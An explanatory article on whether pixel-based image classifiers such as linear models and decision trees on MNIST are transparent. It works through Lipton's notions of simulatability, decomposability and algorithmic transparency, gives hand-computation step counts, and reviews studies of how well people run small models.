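# Pixel-level transparency and human simulatability in image classifiers

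## Pixel models and three meanings of "transparent"

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog and truck, or the ten digits. Most image classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and a person learns very little from reading them. A few kinds of classifier, called pixel models, are simple enough to write out in full, and every step in them refers directly to the brightness of single pixels, the small squares that make up a digital picture.

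People often call pixel models transparent, in contrast to "black box" neural networks. "Transparent" can mean that a person could carry out the whole calculation with pencil and paper, that each part of the calculation means something, or that researchers understand the procedure that produced the model. A model can have one of these properties without the others. Pixel models are useful for distinguishing them because the whole model is visible, so missing information can't explain a reader's failure to understand it.

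### Images, linear classifiers and trees

To a computer, a picture is a grid of whole numbers. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels, with three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255, for a total of 1.44 million numbers. A grey picture needs only one number per pixel. Writing the rows one after another turns the grid into a single list, which is the classifier's only input.

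The usual teaching example is MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits. Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so its list has 784 entries. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled the set in the early 1990s from digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high school students. It has 60,000 images for training, which means setting a model's internal numbers from labelled examples, and 10,000 for testing. Courses and papers still use MNIST because it is small. Telling the digits apart stopped being hard long ago. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) retrained a version of LeNet5, a small neural network from the 1990s, and it misclassified about 0.8 percent of the test images.

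Stanford CS231n has an even smaller example, an image of four pixels. The top row has brightness 56 and 231, the bottom row 24 and 2, and the possible labels are cat, dog and ship. A linear classifier handles such an image by multiplying each input by a weight, adding up the products and a constant, and picking the class with the highest total. Every class has its own weights and its own constant:

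score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b

Here the x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights for one class, and b is that class's constant. The compact form for all classes is f(x, W) = Wx + b, where W is a table with one row of weights per class. With the weights from the course, the calculation fits in a small table.

| Class | Pixel 1 (56) | Pixel 2 (231) | Pixel 3 (24) | Pixel 4 (2) | Constant | Score |
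|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2 × 56 = 11.2 | −0.5 × 231 = −115.5 | 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 | 2.0 × 2 = 4.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5 × 56 = 84.0 | 1.3 × 231 = 300.3 | 2.1 × 24 = 50.4 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship | 0 × 56 = 0 | 0.25 × 231 = 57.75 | 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 | −0.3 × 2 = −0.6 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

The label is dog. (The slide shows 61.95 for ship, which leaves out the constant. The winner is the same either way.)

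Two of the twelve weights are zero, so pixel 4 has no effect on the dog score and pixel 1 has none on the ship score. A model is sparse when most of its weights are zero and only a few inputs affect its output. Some training methods are designed to produce sparse models. The lasso, for example, penalizes large weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. A sparse digit classifier may use a few dozen of the 784 pixels.

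A decision tree applies a sequence of yes/no tests instead of adding up a score. Each answer determines the next test, until the tree reaches a leaf that names a class. Suppose the first test on the four-pixel image is whether pixel 2 is brighter than 127. If it isn't, the label is cat. If it is, the next test is whether pixel 4 is brighter than 50, and the label is ship if it is and dog if it isn't. The image above has 231 at pixel 2 and 2 at pixel 4, so the tree labels it dog after two tests, without using pixels 1 and 3.

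Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer's sums are the class scores. The values in between are called hidden units, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance.

A feature is anything a classifier takes as input or computes on the way to its output. The brightness of one pixel is a feature, and so is "has a closed loop". Much of the trouble with pixel models comes from the difference between these two kinds of feature.

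### Lipton's three notions

The most widely used vocabulary for transparency comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton complained that machine learning papers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what the word meant, and in particular that people repeated "linear models are interpretable, deep networks are not" as if it were obvious. The paper distinguishes three notions of transparency, which apply respectively to the whole model, its parts, and its training. The 2018 revision in *Communications of the ACM* keeps all three in nearly the same words.

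Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed for a prediction. This notion underlies the common view that sparse linear models are easier to understand than dense ones. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is limited enough to confine the vagueness to several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since ten minutes and a week differ by three orders of magnitude. Extreme cases are clear, though, because a billion multiplications at one per second would take more than thirty years.

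Lipton also distinguishes two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. The distinction hardly matters for a linear classifier with no zero weights, since every prediction uses every weight. It matters much more for a decision tree. A tree in which every path runs through twenty tests has more than a million leaves, but classifying one image takes only twenty tests. Someone could run such a tree by hand on many images without understanding how it classifies images in general.

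Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. In Lipton's example, a tree node corresponds to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The weights of a linear model can represent the strength of association between a feature and a label. The inputs themselves must be individually interpretable, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered features. Lipton also warns against trusting weights too readily. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

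The third meaning, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For linear models, researchers understand how the error changes as the weights change (the shape of the error surface), and under suitable conditions they can prove that training reaches a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks, whose training methods worked well for reasons researchers didn't understand. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency; a person who recognises a seven, for example, can't list the steps involved.

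Lipton's most important claim for pixel models is based on simulatability. Linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a linear model with enough inputs or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. Simple parameter counts make this plausible. A linear classifier for MNIST has 784 weights for each of ten classes, or 7,840 in all. A network with four inputs, three hidden units and two outputs has 23 parameters, including constants, and a patient person can run it in a few minutes. The tiny network couldn't read digits, but the comparison shows that a model's family doesn't determine whether a person can follow it. Lipton argues from size, without an experiment on people, and the argument doesn't cover the other two notions of transparency. Lipton agrees with the usual preference for linear models when it comes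 to algorithmic transparency.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) reports that people conventionally treat decision trees and linear regression as transparent and deep learning as opaque, although it notes that a neural network without hidden layers could be simple enough to simulate. (Such a network is a linear classifier.) *Greybox XAI* (2022), which deals with image classification, goes further and lists linear models and decision trees among the types that are always algorithmically transparent.

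Some of this disagreement is about what "algorithmic transparency" means. Lipton tied it to the learning procedure. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* describes it as understanding the procedure a model uses to produce its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) defines it as openness of the mathematical process from input to output. By that definition, every published pixel model is transparent, and so is any neural network with downloadable weights. The definition therefore can't distinguish between them. Lipton's original meaning is more useful here because a model can lack a guarantee about its training.

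Ranking the notions causes more trouble, because simulatability does not guarantee decomposability. *Greybox XAI* puts algorithmic transparency at the bottom, decomposability above it and simulatability at the top. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise describes simulatability as something that a decomposable model gains when it is self-contained enough for a person to reason about as a whole. On this ranking, anyone who can run a model by hand should also be able to say what its parts mean. The four-pixel classifier is a counterexample, because a schoolchild can work out the 437.9 without learning what a bright second pixel has to do with dogs.

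### Why a pixel differs from a column in a table

Billa et al. count the linear models in their benchmark as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight show directly how much a feature contributes. This is arithmetically true of any linear model, including pixel models, but it only helps a reader who knows what the feature represents.

In a hospital's table of patients, the diastolic blood pressure column records the same property of every patient, so a positive weight on it means that the higher the pressure, the higher the predicted risk. In a table where each row is a photograph and each column is a pixel, the column for pixel (14, 9) records the brightness at row 14, column 9 of the frame. That spot may fall on a cat's ear in one photograph and on the sofa in the next. According to a slide in the Stanford CS231n lecture, all pixels change when the camera moves. The column therefore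 doesn't correspond to any single part of a cat, or of anything else. A positive weight on it means only that the brighter this spot is, the higher the score for "cat", which is accurate but close to useless.

Shifting the toy image one pixel to the left and filling the empty column with zeros shows the effect. The top row becomes 231 and 0, and the bottom row becomes 2 and 0. The linear classifier's label is still dog, but the dog score drops from 437.9 to 353.9 and the cat score rises from −96.8 to 47.5, because the bright spot has moved from a pixel with a negative cat weight to one with a positive cat weight. The tree's label changes to cat, because its first test uses pixel 2, which is now 0 instead of 231. The shift also removes part of the old image, which is hard to avoid with only four pixels, but the bright spot has changed only its position.

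Lipton's comparison of linear and deep models needs a correction. Lipton notes that deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, so their features are at least intuitively meaningful. This is true of pixels only in a limited sense. Everyone knows what the brightness of a spot is, and a pixel is not an anonymous or engineered feature, so it can formally meet Lipton's condition on inputs. But it doesn't serve the condition's purpose, because a reader can't say what the brightness of that spot has to do with the class, which an explanation needs to show.

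In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) place tabular data at one extreme and raw data at the other. Each variable in tabular data means something by itself, such as age, sex or number of past strokes. Raw data includes images, sound files and text, where a single pixel, bit or word "is not useful on its own".

That claim is too strong for MNIST. The centre of a handwritten zero is usually empty and the centre of a one usually has ink, so a pixel in the middle of the frame gives fairly reliable information about the digit. This is because the dataset's creators scaled every digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, then placed it in the 28 by 28 frame with its centre of gravity (the average position of its ink) in the middle. Digits therefore vary less in position than cats do in photographs, and each pixel has a fairly consistent meaning across images.

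Yadav and Bottou discovered how much depends on this preparation when they tried to repeat it. The exact steps had been lost, and the published description didn't specify how the makers cropped and resampled the original images or rounded the centre of gravity. Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the procedure by adjusting it until their digits nearly matched the official ones. They found a rounding error in the official set that puts the digits, on average, half a pixel away from the true centre of the frame. A person reading a digit wouldn't care about half a pixel, but when they trained on correctly centred digits instead, performance on the standard test images became substantially worse. Even in the final reconstruction, 147 of the 60,000 training images line up best with their official counterparts after a shift of one whole pixel, because a centre of gravity close to a pixel boundary had landed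 on the other side of it.

Brightness values also carry traces of the old code. Yadav and Bottou found faint periodic patterns in the dark areas of thick strokes, which they traced to a factor of 0.99 in the resampling program. They also found a surplus of pixels with the value 128, which they could not explain. A tree that tests whether some pixel is brighter than 127 would be sensitive to that surplus, but someone reading the tree would not guess this.

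Centring aligns only the average position of the ink, not the individual strokes. A long tail on a nine pulls the centre of gravity down, so centring moves the whole digit up, and the loop lands on different pixels than the loop of a nine with a short tail. Slant and width have similar effects. MNIST is about the best case for a pixel model, because the images were prepared so that each pixel shows roughly the same thing from one example of a digit to the next. That preparation happened before the images reached the model and isn't recorded in its weights.

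### Sparsity, and what interpretability means for images

If a given pixel doesn't show the same thing from one image to the next, using fewer pixels is a doubtful way to make a model easier to understand. Rudin, a strong advocate of sparse models, writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". Rudin recommends sparsity for structured data, such as criminal records, because people can handle only about seven things at once, and the paper presents working rule lists and scoring systems of three to five lines.

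Rudin gives no argument for the remark about pixels, but one follows from the fact that the same pixel can show different things in different images. The limit of about seven applies to items that each mean something to a person, such as an age bracket or a count of prior arrests. Seven brightness values at seven grid positions are few enough to memorise, but they don't describe anything in particular. Rudin and colleagues later asked whether a reader would find a classifier of natural images interpretable if it used only a few pixels, and they clearly expect the answer no. Yet such a model would be about as simulatable as a model can be. Readers who answer yes are thinking of running the model, while those who answer no are thinking of what its parts mean. Rudin's remark therefore holds up well as a claim about decomposability in natural images, though it is at least open to question for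 centred digits. It would be false as a claim about simulatability.

Rudin argues that interpretability needs a separate definition for each domain and that no all-purpose definition can exist. Rudin and colleagues compare this to measures of predictive performance, of which there are dozens, each suited to some purpose. An interpretable model obeys constraints that make it useful to someone or that respect what people know about the subject, such as sparsity in one field, physical laws in another, or a risk that can only rise with some variable in a third. For images, Rudin starts from how experts explain a difficult identification to each other. They point at parts of the picture and say why those parts matter, rather than explaining a bird by listing grid positions.

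People who build a model may pick whichever definition of transparency it happens to meet. Lipton's demand that every claim of interpretability fix a specific definition partly addresses this problem and is compatible with Rudin's view. For a pixel-based tree, this means replacing "this tree is transparent", which is too vague to check, with a testable claim such as "a person can trace this tree in under a minute".

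### Secrecy, training and scale

Writing a model out in full addresses secrecy, which is only one reason people fail to understand an algorithm. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which covers systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and states deliberately keep algorithms secret. Most people lack the technical training to read them. Machine learning also creates its own opacity, because optimisation over a great many dimensions does not match the way people reason.

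Secrecy can be the main obstacle to understanding a model. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is a black box because its formula is a trade secret. Based on the tool's documentation, Rudin thinks it would count as an interpretable model if the company published the formula. Publishing it would help because the formula would be about matters that a judge or a defence lawyer already understands and can dispute.

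Publishing a pixel model also removes the secrecy, but other obstacles to understanding it remain. A reader still has to learn what a weight or a threshold is, though for pixel models that is a short lesson, mostly multiplication and comparison. The mismatch that Burrell describes is harder to remove. Training adjusts the weights on hundreds of pixels together to reduce errors, and nothing in that process favours weights that line up with a stroke, a loop or anything else a person would name. A reader can therefore know all 7,840 weights and follow all the arithmetic, yet have no idea why the model mistakes a particular four for a nine.

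We need evidence to tell whether this happens, and how badly. A person with the complete pixel model has every fact about how it computes its answers. We need to find out what that person can do that someone who has seen only the answers cannot, such as predict the model's answer for a new image, say what a part of it responds to, or tell in advance where it will go wrong.

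## Running a pixel model by hand

Pixel models should do best on simulatability, because each step is a multiplication, an addition or a comparison. Whether a person can run one by hand depends on the number of steps. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* doesn't define a "reasonable time", but the time a given model takes is easy to estimate.

### Counting the steps of a linear classifier

A linear classifier for MNIST needs one multiplication for each of its 7,840 weights. Adding up the products and the constant takes 784 additions per digit, or another 7,840 in total. Finding the highest of the ten scores takes 9 comparisons. The operation count, the number of elementary steps a model takes to classify one input, is therefore 15,689. A clerk with a calculator who follows instructions carefully and needs five seconds per step would take almost 22 hours without a break to classify one image.

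Five seconds per step is a guess, but a clerk who needed only one second would still spend more than four hours. The clerk can skip the black pixels without changing the result, because their value is zero. An MNIST digit fits into a box of 20 by 20 pixels, so at most 400 pixels aren't black. Skipping the black ones cuts the work to about 8,000 steps, or 11 hours at five seconds each.

Sparsity helps more. With 100 nonzero weights per digit, the classifier needs 1,000 multiplications, 1,000 additions and the same 9 comparisons, which take the clerk a little under three hours. To finish in under ten minutes, the clerk could use at most five pixels per digit, or 109 steps in total.

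Classifying a photograph by hand is impractical. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a linear classifier with 1,000 classes needs 150,528,000 multiplications. At five seconds each, these would take the clerk nearly 24 years working nonstop, not counting the additions.

Long calculations are also prone to error. If the clerk makes one slip per thousand steps on average, the chance of finishing without a slip is about 13 percent for the 100-weight version and about one in 6.6 million for the full classifier. A small slip in a linear classifier often does no harm, because it changes one score slightly and the same digit still has the highest score. After 22 hours, the clerk would usually have the right label, even though some of the scores would almost always be wrong.

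### One path and the whole tree

A decision tree is far quicker to run. Slack, Friedler and colleagues counted a tree's steps by tracing a program as it ran (*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, 2019). Each level takes three steps: reading a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with a threshold. They counted 17 steps for an input that ended at depth 5 and 32 for one at depth 10. Both figures fit three steps per level plus two, presumably for the last check and reading the label. A pixel tree with a path of 20 tests would therefore need 62 steps.

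| Model | Steps for one image | Time at five seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten digits, all weights | 15,689 | 21.8 hours |
| Linear, ten digits, 100 weights each | 2,009 | 2.8 hours |
| Linear, ten digits, 5 weights each | 109 | 9 minutes |
| Tree, path of 20 tests | 62 | 5 minutes |
| Linear, 224 by 224 colour image, 1,000 classes | about 301 million | 48 years |

Five minutes is a generous estimate, because a clerk reading a diagram can see where a path ends and only has to make the 20 comparisons. But one wrong comparison puts the clerk on a different branch, which may end at a different digit.

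Trees trained on MNIST pixels are about this deep. In *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms*, Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues (2019) used several training methods, including CART, a standard one that repeatedly picks the single test that best separates the remaining examples. Their CART trees had a longest path of 19 tests on average, had about 900 leaves, and labelled 88 percent of the test images correctly. The total number of nodes in such a tree is twice the number of leaves, minus one (*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, 2023), so these trees had roughly 1,800 nodes, of which about 900 were tests.

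In one run, the clerk follows a single path through such a tree, and even the longest path covers only about 2 percent of the tests. In *Tree in Tree*, Zhu and Shoaran (2021) measured an average of 12.3 tests per path in a CART tree with 1,000 tests.

At five seconds per node, reading all 1,800 nodes of the tree once would take two and a half hours, much less than a single run of the full linear classifier. Explaining how the tree recognises a 3 is harder than reading the nodes or following one path, because the reader has to find every leaf labelled 3 (there could easily be ninety), write down the pixel tests that lead to each, and work out what the lists have in common.

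Researchers disagree about which of the two sizes matters. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks so that small decision trees could imitate them, and measured a tree by its average path length. They reasoned that simulation means carrying out every calculation behind a prediction, and that counting all nodes would penalise an accurate tree with short paths for most inputs and complicated logic for a few unusual ones. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) likewise limits the number of decision steps per prediction.

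By contrast, *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) counts every node in a tree when measuring "decision complexity", which it defines as the minimum number of parameters a model needs for a prediction. The count doesn't quite fit the definition, since a prediction uses only the nodes on one path, but it is a sensible measure of how much there is to survey.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. The linear classifier with 100 weights per digit is simpler by size, with 1,010 nonzero weights and constants against roughly 1,800 nodes in the MNIST tree. By steps per image, the tree is simpler by a factor of more than thirty. Something similar happened with Zhu and Shoaran's decision graphs, which resemble trees except that several paths can share a test. On MNIST, a graph with 600 tests was right 90.9 percent of the time, while the best CART tree had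 about 1,100 tests and was right 88.6 percent of the time. But sharing tests makes paths longer, so a graph can be smaller than a tree and still take more steps to run. At 1,000 tests, the average path through a graph had 27.3 tests, more than double the figure for a tree.

Billa et al. list decision trees as simulatable without specifying a size. The MNIST trees are simulatable for a single prediction, but not as whole models. Combining trees makes both the prediction and the model harder to simulate. Zhu and Shoaran also trained a random forest, a set of trees that vote on the label, with 100 trees and no size limit. It reached 95.7 percent on MNIST with 292,000 tests in total. If each path has 15 tests, the clerk needs 1,500 comparisons per image, which takes about two hours, and nobody could survey the whole forest.

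### How well people run small models

These times assume a clerk who doesn't lose interest or misread the instructions. Slack and colleagues tested 1,000 real people, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They analysed the 930 who answered a simple addition question correctly and said they had fully tried. Each participant received three models in random order: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear classifier for two classes that converts its total into a probability) and a neural network with only three units per hidden layer. The tree was presented as a flow chart, and the other two as fill-in-the-blank worksheets that required only basic arithmetic.

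The models used two, three or five inputs. The researchers had also planned a version with ten, but dropped it because pilot participants took so long. Ten is about an eightieth of the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

Participants first worked out the model's yes/no answer for a given input. They then answered a "what if" question about the model's output after a small change to one input. They could see their earlier calculation for this second task, but the worksheets had no blanks for a new one. The researchers chose the cases so that guessing would give 50 percent accuracy on either task.

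| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did best with trees by a wide margin. On the "what if" question, their results for the network were not significantly different from guessing. For plain simulation, the study found no significant difference between logistic regression and the network, perhaps because the worksheets looked similar.

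The percentages overstate how many participants could run the models, because a guess has a 50 percent chance of being right. If everyone who couldn't run a model guessed, 77 percent correct means that about 54 percent of participants could run the tree. The figure is 27 percent for logistic regression and 20 percent for the network. This correction is crude, since a person who makes a small slip can still reach the right answer, but the percentages are low for models with at most five inputs.

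Part of the trouble with logistic regression may come from the worksheet. Its last step was to raise 2.7 to the power of minus the total, add 1, divide 1 by the result, and answer yes if this came to at least 0.5. That happens exactly when the total is zero or more, so anyone who understood the formula could have skipped this calculation, the most error-prone on the page, and just checked the sign of the total.

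Participants took longer as the number of operations rose for all three models, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Accuracy fell clearly as the number rose for trees, but showed no clear trend for regressions or networks. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. But the study can't distinguish a threshold at 100 operations from a general difficulty with networks, because only networks were that large. The researchers thought comparable trees and regressions would take up too much room on the screen.

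If the threshold is real, the tree with a 20-test path is below it and the linear classifier with 100 weights per digit exceeds it by a factor of twenty. The comparison is rough because Slack and colleagues counted a program's operations, which aren't quite the same as a person's steps.

If one pixel becomes brighter, the clerk can update a linear pixel model's ten scores in about 30 steps by multiplying the change by that pixel's weight for each digit and adding the result to that digit's score. But people usually ask what would happen if the digit were further to the left or the stroke were thicker. Such a change can look small, but it alters many pixels at once, so the clerk has to redo much of the original calculation.

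In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes a set of rules hard to use. They wrote decision sets (lists of if-then rules) about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Participants had to recommend something that fitted the rules, check a recommendation, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter the result. The researchers ran six experiments with 150 people each and kept only the 367 participants who did well enough on practice questions and didn't take suspiciously long over an answer.

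More complicated rules took longer. An extra line added about one second and an extra defined concept about six, although the effect of extra lines was statistically significant only for the recipes. No kind of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people slowed down on harder rules. Excluding everyone who failed the practice questions also raised accuracy. The result doesn't contradict the decline in accuracy that Slack and colleagues found for trees. Careful people can keep their error rate down up to a point by taking more time, but the longest rule set in these experiments had around ten lines, and running a pixel model by hand can take thousands of steps.

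Another of their results counts against using speed as a measure of understanding. Some rules relied on intermediate concepts. In one version, each concept had a name and its own line, while in the other its conditions were written out inside the longer rules. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster without the names. Lage and colleagues suggest that the named version may have been harder to scan. Still, a reader would want the names to explain the rules to someone else.

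### Correct steps without understanding

Both experiments were designed to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results. Slack and colleagues generated artificial data and labelled the inputs a, b, c and so on, so people ran the models, often correctly, without knowing what any of the inputs meant. Lage and colleagues used familiar inputs, such as sunny weather or a sore throat, but they invented the rules connecting them to foods and drugs, and asked each question about a different alien. Participants could apply a rule without knowing why it should hold.

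The same can happen with a pixel model. The clerk gets a list of 784 numbers, a table of weights and ten classes labelled A to J, and after 22 hours reports class D. The person who wrote the instructions knows that D stands for 3, but the clerk doesn't need to know that, or that the numbers came from a picture. If the clerk later learns both facts and someone asks why the image was classified as a 3, the clerk can answer that class D had the highest total. That is true of every image the model classifies as a 3, so it doesn't explain the result for this particular image.

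The clerk has also written down 7,840 products and could reasonably look for the largest ones. That step goes beyond running the model, since it isn't in the instructions, and it helps only if a large product at some position in the grid means something.

The difference between following a tree and recognising a digit is easier to see when the tree is wrong. The CART trees in the comparison by Zharmagambetov and colleagues mislabelled about 12 percent of the MNIST test images, or roughly 1,200 of 10,000. A clerk who ran such a tree on an image it mislabels would carry out every step correctly, notice nothing unusual, and end up with the wrong digit. Someone who glanced at the picture would recognise the digit and spot the error at once.

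Researchers still treat people's ability to run a model by hand as evidence that the model is interpretable. In *ReShap* (2026), a paper on programs that choose actions in games, 50 participants saw situations from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. Success would show that people can follow the tree, but not that they know why the action is a good one.

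The clerk can also be a language model. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) wanted statistical tools that AI agents can read, so they gave a language model the printed form of a small statistical model, such as an equation, and scored its answers to questions about it. Many of their 200 questions require computing the output for a given input, while others require finding an input that would produce a given output. In one example, a linear equation with three inputs, the language model passed three tests but failed to find the input for a given output, although the equation contained everything it needed. Being able to compute a model's output therefore doesn't guarantee being able to work back to an input, even when the model is this small.

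Slack and colleagues call their tasks a lower bound, meaning that nobody should call a model interpretable if people can't do them. They don't claim that running a model by hand amounts to understanding it. Using simulatability as a minimum requirement is reasonable, but it's a mistake to treat it as sufficient.

### What a check by hand is worth

Running a model by hand can be useful even if it explains nothing. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a computer program. The attorney may want to check that the program calculated the score correctly, and can do so just by following the steps. Courts and offices make mistakes such as entering the wrong number or using an outdated version of a formula, and anyone who can redo the calculation can catch them without trusting the software.

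A pixel model offers this benefit in full, because anyone with the image and the published tree can confirm in a few minutes that the tree leads to the label 3. If it doesn't, someone has changed the image, the tree or the label. Checking a linear classifier by hand takes much longer, and most people would sensibly write a short program instead. A program would work just as well for a large neural network with published weights, so the advantage of the pixel model is that people can check it without a computer, which matters only to someone who can't trust any available computer.

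Unlike someone running a pixel model, the attorney can dispute the entries as well as the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where clinicians who can simulate a model can compare its intermediate steps with their own expertise and notice when a prediction rests on a bias in the data. No expert knows whether the pixel at row 14, column 9 of a handwritten 3 should be brighter than 127, so a reader can check that the comparison is correct but has no independent reason to accept or reject the test itself.

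European data protection law makes a similar distinction between disclosing an algorithm and explaining its result. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer asked how the assessment worked. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment in the case, merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A summary on cdbf.ch, a Swiss legal site, adds that a detailed description of every stage of the decision isn't enough either. The customer must be able to understand and challenge the result.

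The Court suggested that it could help to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. For a credit score, the explanation might be that a higher income would have been enough. For a pixel tree, it might be that the label would have been 8 if the pixel at row 14, column 9 had been brighter. The clerk can verify this in minutes, but it is no reason to think the label should have been 8.

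## What the weight on a pixel tells a reader

A linear classifier trained on MNIST has 784 weights for each digit, one per pixel. The weights are hard to interpret as a list, but a reader can arrange them in the same 28 by 28 grid as the pixels and colour the positive ones blue and the negative ones red. The picture for 0 shows a rough blue ring around a blank centre, and the picture for 3 shows the curves of a 3. These pictures are the best argument for linear pixel models, because the reader can see every weight at once and recognise a shape in them.

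### Weights as a template

The pictures look like digits because a linear classifier compares each image with a template. The score is high when the ink lies on pixels with positive weights and not on those with negative weights. Someone who has seen the ring can guess that a 0 written far to one side will score badly, because much of its ink will miss it. The clerk who spent 22 hours doing the same model's arithmetic had no basis for that guess.

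Each class has only one template, which has to fit all its examples. This works for the centred MNIST digits, since most zeros have their ink in roughly the same ring. But if half the horses in a set of photographs face left and half face right, the template for "horse" has to match a head at either end. The sky and grass in a photograph also contribute to the total, while MNIST's black background adds nothing.

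Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested how well classifiers recognise a shape when its position varies. Their 64-by-64-pixel images showed a T or an L, each made of four square blocks, on a noisy background. When the T was always near the top left and the L near the bottom right, a linear classifier labelled 89.7 percent of the test images correctly on plain noise. When either shape could appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees, linear classifiers did no better than guessing, however strongly the shape stood out. A small convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns all over the image, reached 100 percent.

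The T and the L cover the same number of pixels, and over many images a given pixel belongs to one about as often as to the other. No single pixel is evidence for either class, so the best template is nearly blank.

Even the MNIST pictures are easy to misread, because a weight matters only in comparison with the other classes' weights for the same pixel. In the four-pixel classifier from the first section, pixel 1 has a weight of 0.2 for cat and 1.5 for dog. Brightening it by 10 adds 2 to the cat score and 15 to the dog score, so it counts against cat even though its cat weight is positive. Adding the same number to a pixel's weight for all ten digits would change the colours in all ten pictures without changing any of the classifier's labels.

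Some of the coloured specks may mean nothing. Many training programs start from small random weights and change each weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, its weight keeps its random starting value, unless the program also penalises large weights.

### A weight on a pixel that carries no signal

The ring suggests a simple rule for reading the pictures, which is that a large weight marks a pixel where the classes differ. Two pixels are enough to break this rule. Suppose that pixel 1 lies on the object and records s + d. Here s is the signal, which differs between the classes, and d is the brightness of the background, which varies from image to image regardless of the class. Pixel 2 lies beside the object and records only the background:

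x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second from the first leaves exactly s, so the perfect classifier has weights 1 and −1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses this case to illustrate a problem that Haufe and other colleagues described in 2014 for linear models of brain imaging data.

For example, suppose s is 20 in class A and 0 in class B, and d is equally likely to be 50 or 100 in either class.

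| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 1 − pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, dark background | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Class A, bright background | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Class B, dark background | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Class B, bright background | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Pixel 2 alone can't separate the classes, because it takes the same values in both. Pixel 1 alone, with a single cut-off, classifies at best three of the four images correctly. Pixel 1 minus pixel 2, with a cut-off of 10, classifies all four correctly. Pixel 2 has weight because subtracting it removes the background from pixel 1. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

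A suppressor's weight can be larger in magnitude than the signal pixel's. If pixel 2 recorded the background at a third of its strength, it would need a weight of −3 and would stand out most in a picture of the weights.

The remedy that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, with each pixel's own variance on the diagonal. The result, Cov(x)w, is the activation pattern. Because s and d vary independently, its two entries are:

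Pixel 1: (Var(s) + Var(d)) × 1 + Var(d) × (−1) = Var(s)

Pixel 2: Var(d) × 1 + Var(d) × (−1) = 0

In the four images, Var(s) is 100 and Var(d) is 625, so the entry for pixel 1 is 725 − 625 = 100 and the entry for pixel 2, the suppressor, is 625 − 625 = 0. Each entry is the covariance between one pixel and the classifier's score, which measures whether the pixel tends to be brighter when the score is higher. Pixel 2 shows no such tendency, because the score equals s and pixel 2 contains only d.

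For linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to train a linear classifier, the activation pattern is proportional to the average image of one class minus the average image of the other. Here the averages are (95, 75) and (75, 75), which differ by (20, 0). This makes the pattern easy to understand, but a reader could get the same picture from the training images without looking at the model.

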